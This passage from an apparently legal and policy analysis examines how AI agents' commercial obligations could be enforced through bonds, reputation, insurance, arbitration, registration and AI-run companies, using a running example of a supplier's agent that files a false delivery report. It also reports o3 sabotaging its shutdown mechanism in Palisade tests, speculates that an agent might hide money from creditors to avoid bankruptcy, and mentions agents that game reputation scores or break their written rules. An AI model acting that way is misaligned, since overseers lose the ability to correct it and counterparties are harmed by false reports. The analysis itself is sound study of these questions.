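An agent that loses its bond can return under a new name. This matters little if every order requires a full bond in advance, since F would have to put up another €6,000 before it could cheat again. It matters more when companies ask for less security from suppliers with good records. In the computing network, a banned worker can rejoin for free, but the network doesn't yet hold any of its earnings as collateral, so it checks the worker's first jobs intensively. A new worker needs about 16 checks to build up full collateral at 200 jobs a day, and about 26 at 20,000 jobs a day.

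This works because each job is small. F, by contrast, needed only one false report to gain €5,400. The distributor could get similar protection by limiting new suppliers' first orders to a few dozen sensors.

### Reputation and exclusion

A good reputation works like a bond, because a supplier that loses it loses future profits. If 90% of false reports are detected, F's false report stops being worthwhile if it would cost F €6,000 in future profit, the amount F earns on five full orders. The distributor may not place five more orders, but F's other customers might, so a reputation visible to all of them deters F more than the risk of losing one customer.

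Tomašev and colleagues describe a public ledger that records whether an agent finished each task, met its deadlines and stayed within its limits. They note that an agent could earn a good score by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. F might complete a hundred €20 orders honestly and then cheat on one worth €7,200. Signed credentials would be harder to exploit, since "delivered 400 sensors on time" is better evidence that an agent will fill the next large order than an overall score of 98%.

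Customers can abuse a reputation system too. One might falsely report that a competitor's agent had failed, or create many fake customers to praise its own agent. It is also unclear whose reputation is being measured. If F switches its agent to a new model, the old model's record may not predict the new one's behaviour well, though it is still some evidence of how F runs its business.

In the same proposal, an agent with a low score would face spending caps and mandatory human oversight, and a sudden drop would immediately cancel its access permissions. These measures can stop an agent before it does more damage, but they could also interrupt the work of an agent whose score fell because of a false report.

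A platform can also exclude an agent altogether. Zhang and Xu would let platforms exclude only uncertified agents. They want rejected agents to be able to appeal and certified agents to remain under monitoring, because certifiers make mistakes. They also warn that a certification standard that is too costly or opaque could shut out competitors instead of protecting customers.

### Insurance

Insurance would help a small firm that has to compensate a customer before it can recover the money from a large developer. The insurer pays the customer and then pursues the developer, which the insurer can better afford to do than the small firm.

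Ordinary business liability policies fit the sensor order poorly because they mainly cover injuries and property damage. Insurers have also begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude claims arising from generative AI. One specialist policy, developed by the start-up Armilla and offered by insurers at Lloyd's of London since 2025, covers claims against a company whose AI tool performs worse than expected. It might cover a case like Moffatt's, but an insurer would be unlikely to pay if F had told its agent to lie.

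A company can lower its insurance premiums by describing its agent as safer than it is. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies the same formula as for a bond, so the penalty for a false description must be at least the gain divided by the chance of discovery. If a company saves €2,000 in premiums by falsely stating that a person approves every large payment, with a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty must be at least €20,000. At 1%, it must be at least €200,000, which many small firms couldn't pay. The paper concludes that when discovery is this rare, the insurer must either improve its checks or accept a risk that is "not financially bondable".

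An insurer can influence how companies run their agents if it checks what they do. It might charge less if a company's ordering system rejects prices above a limit, or refuse to pay if the company switched off its logs. Without such conditions, insurance can make companies less careful, because the insurer bears the loss.

### Arbitration and the Legal Context Protocol

An arbitrator is a private judge the parties agree to use, usually in their contract. Courts in most countries enforce arbitrators' decisions, called awards, with little review. Arbitration can therefore replace a trial, though the winner may still need a court to collect the money. Arbitration binds only those who agreed to it, so the retailer could not bring F into its arbitration with the distributor unless F had consented.

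Arbitrators have to know what the parties agreed. In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* presented an open standard for recording this when AI agents make deals. Its founding contributors include Google, IBM and the payments company Circle. The protocol works as follows:

1. Before the deal, the agent retrieves the terms, which can include the governing law and how to settle disputes.
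2. It computes a digital fingerprint of the terms and compares it with the one quoted for the transaction.
3. If they match and the agent goes ahead, the payment record includes the fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms.
4. In a later dispute, either side can recompute the fingerprint from its copy to prove that these were the terms.

The protocol would prevent the distributor from denying that the sensor order contained a second deadline. It would not show whether "1,000 units" meant single sensors or boxes of ten, or whether F had shipped anything. The American Arbitration Association acknowledges that the protocol makes an agreement provable but does not make it enforceable.

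PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reported in September that the protocol halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. That conflicts with the association's statement that the protocol is "not a checkpoint in the transaction" and can't block a deal. A company could program its agent to pause when it finds unusual terms, but the protocol itself would not pause it.

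The association also uses AI to decide disputes more cheaply. According to the American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, the parties submit documents, and the AI summarises their claims for them to correct. The AI then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary, and signs. At its launch, the tool handled only construction disputes between two parties, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026). The same format could suit the retailer's €1,800 claim, where the order and the delivery count would settle most questions. But with only two parties allowed in each case, the distributor and F would need a separate one, and the two arbitrators might disagree about what F's agent had reported.

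A human arbitrator may be legally necessary as well as reassuring. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that it is unclear how much automation the century-old American arbitration statute permits. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. It also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance in an award without obvious errors. An arbitrator who signs nearly every AI draft unchanged could expose the awards to the same challenge.

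Smart contracts still need arbitrators, because a program can release money on false evidence. In July 2026, the American Arbitration Association set up a specialist panel for such cases (*AAA® Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract and Digital Asset Disputes*, 2026).

### Changing the agent's behaviour or taking its owner's money

The Airlock restricts what an agent can do, whatever its instructions or incentives. Spending caps and cancelled permissions do the same more crudely. All three work even if the agent's owner is bankrupt. Escrow, bonds, insurance and arbitration awards only move money between companies, so an agent that forfeits its owner's €6,000 loses nothing of its own.

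A bond can still affect the agent indirectly, but only if the agent knows about it. If F tells its agent about the bond and instructs it to maximise profit, the agent may work out that lying is unprofitable. The models that Sajja and colleagues tested responded to financial incentives when deciding whether to break a contract. But neither they nor Wyse and colleagues varied the size of a penalty, so their experiments don't show how large a bond would have to be to change a model's behaviour.

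Enforcing an obligation through the owner is more dependable, because the owner can choose a better model, give it clearer instructions or check its reports. This matters most for honest mistakes. A threat can't deter them, but F could have caught one by comparing its agent's report with its warehouse log.

A €6,000 bond would not give F a financial reason to make that comparison. It is just large enough to cancel the gain from a false report, so on average F neither wins nor loses by leaving the error in place. If the comparison costs c and a fraction q of reports are wrong, F saves money by checking only when

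q(pB − G) ≥ c

If the comparison costs €50 and one report in fifty is wrong, the bond has to be about €8,780. F would then check its agent's reports out of self-interest, even if the agent didn't know about the bond.

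## Could an AI agent answer for its own obligations?

If a court ordered F's agent to pay the retailer's €1,800, the agent would have no account to pay it from. Several scholars and the government of Argentina want AI agents, or companies that AI agents run, to have their own assets and debts.

These ideas differ a good deal, though people call them all AI personhood. A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name. Companies are legal persons, so legal personhood doesn't imply consciousness or moral worth.

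| Proposal | Who owes the debt | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Full legal personhood | The agent, like any other person | Whatever the agent owns |
| Limited capacity | The agent, but only for its contracts and the harm it causes | Assets registered in its name |
| A company or fund | A company that the agent runs, or a fund set up for victims | The company's capital or the fund |

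### Electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good the damage they caused. The Parliament's legal affairs committee had called liability for such damage "a crucial issue", according to *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2023). The attraction was that a victim could collect even if no person had been careless. But a robot can pay only if someone gives it money. Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund, both also on the Parliament's list of options, could pay victims without making the robot a person.

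More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. In October 2020, the Parliament itself passed a resolution on AI liability stating that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU's new product rules instead make manufacturers liable.

No country seems to have made an AI agent a legal person with its own debts. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had given citizenship to a robot called Sophia, but this was mostly publicity. Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. Those laws might not stop an AI agent from running a company, since the company would be the legal person.

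### Rights to own and to contract

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argued for a narrower set of rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), which they said would protect people as well as AI systems. They were concerned about capable AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. If people can switch off such a system at any time, and it can harm them, each side may gain by striking first. But if the system can own property and enforce contracts, both sides can profit from a long series of trades that fighting would end.

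F's agent would then own the €18 it earned on each sensor, and the distributor could sue it. Being open to lawsuits would also help the agent, since few companies would pay in advance if they couldn't sue the seller.

Cullen O'Keefe and coauthors would impose legal duties directly on AI agents without necessarily making them legal persons, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They want developers to design agents for high-stakes work to refuse illegal actions, even when breaking the law would advance their principals' goals. This could prevent some false reports, but it wouldn't give the retailer anyone to collect from if an agent sent one anyway.

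To collect, the retailer needs a debtor with an address, an account and someone who can appear in court, and a registered company already has all three.

### One debtor for many members

Before companies had a separate legal existence, investors could lose everything they owned if a business failed. They wanted close control as a result, so businesses rarely had more than a few owners, as the Future of Life Institute explains. The modern company solved this problem with legal personhood and limited liability, under which owners risk only the money they put in.

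The company also gives creditors a single debtor. Suppose a packer, a driver and a manager at F each make a small mistake, and 300 sensors go missing as a result. The distributor can claim against F without working out whose mistake mattered most.

*Distributional AGI Safety* recommends similar legal and technical structures for groups of AI agents, in which no single agent may be fully responsible for what the group does. Suppose the agents of the distributor, supplier E and supplier F belonged to a registered group with a shared fund. The retailer could collect its €1,800 from the fund even if the distributor were bankrupt, and the members could argue afterwards about who should refill it. However, E's money in the fund would be at risk because of F, even though E delivered all 600 of its sensors. Careful suppliers would want to keep unreliable ones out or charge them more to join.

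The group also has to exist before the loss. Agents that find one another during a task have no shared fund or list of members, so a court that treated them as one debtor would still have to decide which companies must pay.

Shruti Rajagopalan identifies another limit to the analogy in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Legal systems have recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including Roman associations, Hindu idols and rivers, but these have always acted through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question and replace. An AI agent can act without one, so she argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the law should concentrate on enforcement.

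### Companies that AI agents run

American law may already allow an AI agent to run a company. In 2014, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern showed that anyone can in effect make an algorithm a legal person by putting it in control of a limited liability company, as LoPucki (2021) recounts in *Algorithmic Entities*. LoPucki thinks such companies would be useful mostly for crime and wants to ban them.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) draw the opposite conclusion in *How to Count AIs*. They expect AI agents to do business whether or not the law recognises them, and would prefer that the agents do so under registered names. They propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and defend lawsuits. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was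 publicly recorded.

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill along these lines on 29 May 2026. BusinessDay notes that the bill would recognise the company, not the AI that runs it, as a legal person. In Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), President Javier Milei argues that if such companies are riskier than others, victims have an even greater need for identifiable assets to claim against.

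Even the bill's most autonomous type of company would still need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). At formation, it would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations.

*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) supports the general idea of a bill on automated companies but criticises the details. An automated company would have to state in its charter that it is automated, put "Automatizada" in its name, and pay for harm its agents caused. But the bill doesn't require a registry or a way to prove which company an agent belongs to, so a victim might not know whom to sue. A competing bill, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* (Cámara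 de Diputados), includes rules on identifying a company's real owners and protecting third parties.

A Senate committee took up the government's bill again in August 2026, according to La Nación's *Senado* (2026). La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reports that specialists who spoke there disagreed about the bill.

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, would register the agents themselves, at one of three levels:

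- **Basic registration** gives an agent a unique identifier, so that the legal system can see it.
- **Standard registration** gives it a defined legal status, with protections that encourage people to register voluntarily. Werbach treats limited liability as one such incentive.
- **Full registration** also requires a surety bond, which is a guarantee of payment if the debtor defaults, and a contract that both people and software can read, for settling disputes.

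Werbach expects the registry to give insurers the information they need to cover AI agents, which would give companies another reason to register them. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, also recommends registration and identification for autonomous agents. The retailer could learn from basic registration whose agent had sent the false report, but only full registration would set money aside.

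### Which copy owes the debt?

Suppose F runs three copies of its agent on 1 June, switches them to a new model on 5 June and deletes them all on 20 June, before anyone sues. If the copy that sent the false report were the debtor, the debt would disappear when F deleted that copy. If the underlying model were the debtor, every other business using that model could end up sharing F's debt.

Arbel and colleagues avoid the problem by attaching debts to the company. Each A-corp has a secret digital key, and the law would treat an action as the company's only if it carried a digital signature that traced back to that key. The company would still owe its debts even if someone replaced or deleted every agent in it, just as F still owes its debts after all its employees have left.

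The agent with the key can give other agents limited permissions, such as to compare prices or spend up to $100. A seller's software checks that the permission covers the deal. The company can't get out of the deal later by arguing that one of these agents misused its permission, so the agent with the key has a reason to grant permissions sparingly.

This system could have prevented the dispute over sensors at €23. If the retailer's purchasing agent had carried a permission to pay at most €20, the distributor's agent would have known that the higher price was unauthorised. But it would also have known that it could charge €20, even if it had been willing to accept €17. Companies might therefore want a way to check that a price is within the limit without revealing the limit.

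### What would the agent lose?

Arbel and colleagues want A-corps to influence how AI agents behave and to compensate victims. They compare an agent to a shop employee who attacks someone. The law can punish the employee as well as the employer, because the employee knows what he is planning and can most easily prevent the attack. Similarly, an AI agent's owner often can't predict or monitor everything it does.

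Arbel and colleagues argue that a court judgment can deter an agent even if it doesn't fear punishment. Whatever its goal, an agent needs money and computing power to pursue it, so losing them to a judgment makes the goal harder to reach. An agent that plans ahead should therefore avoid breaking a contract when it would lose more to a judgment than it would gain from the breach. It should also be careful about sharing control of the company. Arbel and colleagues expect companies that share control badly to run out of money and disappear.

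This argument is plausible for an agent that runs a business for years. It is much weaker if F starts an agent to fill one order and then deletes it, because a judgment in September can't take anything the agent needed in June. The judgment might hurt later agents at the same company, but that matters to the first one only if it shares their goals. Badly run companies may also leave unpaid debts when they disappear, and their customers then bear the loss.

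An agent that does care about its assets might protect them illegally. By Milei's summary, the historian Yuval Noah Harari made two objections to Argentina's bill: an AI may be reckless because it can't go to prison, and it would do everything in its power to avoid bankruptcy, which for an AI would be like death. Milei thinks these objections contradict each other, and he expects AI companies to be more cautious than human managers. But an agent could be very cautious about bankruptcy and still hide money from its creditors if it thought that was the best way to survive.

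Some evidence supports this concern. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them they would never run again. These tests did not involve debts, and o3 is an old model, but the results suggest that threatening to take away an agent's computing power could encourage evasion as well as compliance.

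### Could the owner walk away?

Critics fear that companies would use AI personhood to avoid responsibility, much as Air Canada seemed to suggest its chatbot was a separate legal entity. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said on 25 September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). He said that when companies had claimed an AI system escaped human control, the records later showed that it had followed someone's instructions. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

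Ferguson's remarks fit the Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's assistant as "a tool, not a person", but they are not law. As Brinsa points out, they also don't quite fit the PocketOS deletion, where the agent broke its written rules but used only the access it had.

Waltermann considers it a misconception that making an AI legally responsible would let others escape responsibility. Holding an agent responsible doesn't have to reduce its owner's responsibility. A court can hold both an employee and an employer liable for the same injury, and it could do the same with an agent and its owner.

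Limited liability, however, reduces what an owner has to pay, and Arbel and colleagues favour it for A-corps. They think it would encourage people to register their agents, and that owners would still be careful because they could lose their investment. Milei goes further and calls limited liability "not a luxury but a precondition" for AI-run companies, quoted in PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*.

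An owner would still be liable for ordering an agent to do something wrong or for carelessly creating a harmful one. Courts can also make owners pay a company's debts ("pierce the veil") if they gave it too little money, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. Arbel and colleagues want courts to apply these exceptions aggressively to A-corps and would consider unlimited liability if the exceptions proved inadequate.

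These exceptions would help someone with a large claim, but proving that F had left its agent's company short of money could easily cost the retailer more than €1,800. F can already limit its liability with an ordinary company, but AI agents could make the problem worse by setting up and running hundreds of small companies at little cost. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration fees and capital requirements would discourage this, but a €50 fee wouldn't discourage anyone who stood to gain €5,400 from a false report.

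The company analogy may also fail for moral blame. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that corporations and AI agents are too different for the moral responsibility of one to be a model for the other's. But a company can owe money without deserving blame, so their objection doesn't rule out a fund that pays the retailer.

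### F's agent with €1,000

Suppose the law made F's agent the only debtor for the retailer's €1,800 loss, and the agent had €1,000. The retailer would bear the other €800. If the distributor also claimed the €5,400 it had overpaid, the two would normally share the money in proportion to their claims, and the retailer would get only €250.

The distributor paid €7,200 for the order, so the agent would have as little as €1,000 only if most of the money had gone elsewhere, perhaps to F. Creditors can often reverse a transfer that leaves a debtor unable to pay, but they have to go to court. If nobody did, F would gain €5,400 and lose the agent's €1,000, leaving it €4,400 ahead even if every false report were discovered.

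Capital of €1,800 would pay the retailer if there were no other creditors. Paying both the retailer and the distributor would take €7,200. Deterring the false report is a separate problem and would take about €6,000, the same as a bond without escrow.

Another problem with a fixed minimum is that an agent can keep accepting orders. Suppose F's agent has €1,800 and ten open orders, each with a 2% chance of leading to a €1,800 claim. If the failures are independent, there is only about a 1.6% chance of two or more, and the average amount left unpaid is about €31. But if one faulty update would make all ten orders fail together, there is a 2% chance of €18,000 in claims, and the average amount left unpaid is €324.

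Copies of an agent are likely to share the same faults, so the agent's required capital should rise with the total value of its open orders. The software that signs its contracts could enforce this by rejecting any order that would raise the agent's possible debts above its assets. The software would have to count every open order and prevent F from withdrawing money that the agent might still owe.

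Insurance would tie up less money. A policy that paid claims above the first €1,000 would cover the retailer's missing €800. With a 2% chance of a claim, the policy would cost about €16 an order, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. F's agent would still lose its own €1,000 first, which would give whoever controls that money a reason to be careful.

However, an insurer would probably refuse to pay if the agent had lied deliberately. Legislators could require the insurer to pay the retailer anyway and let it recover the money from F. The retailer would then get its full €1,800, but F would be liable for its agent's debt again.
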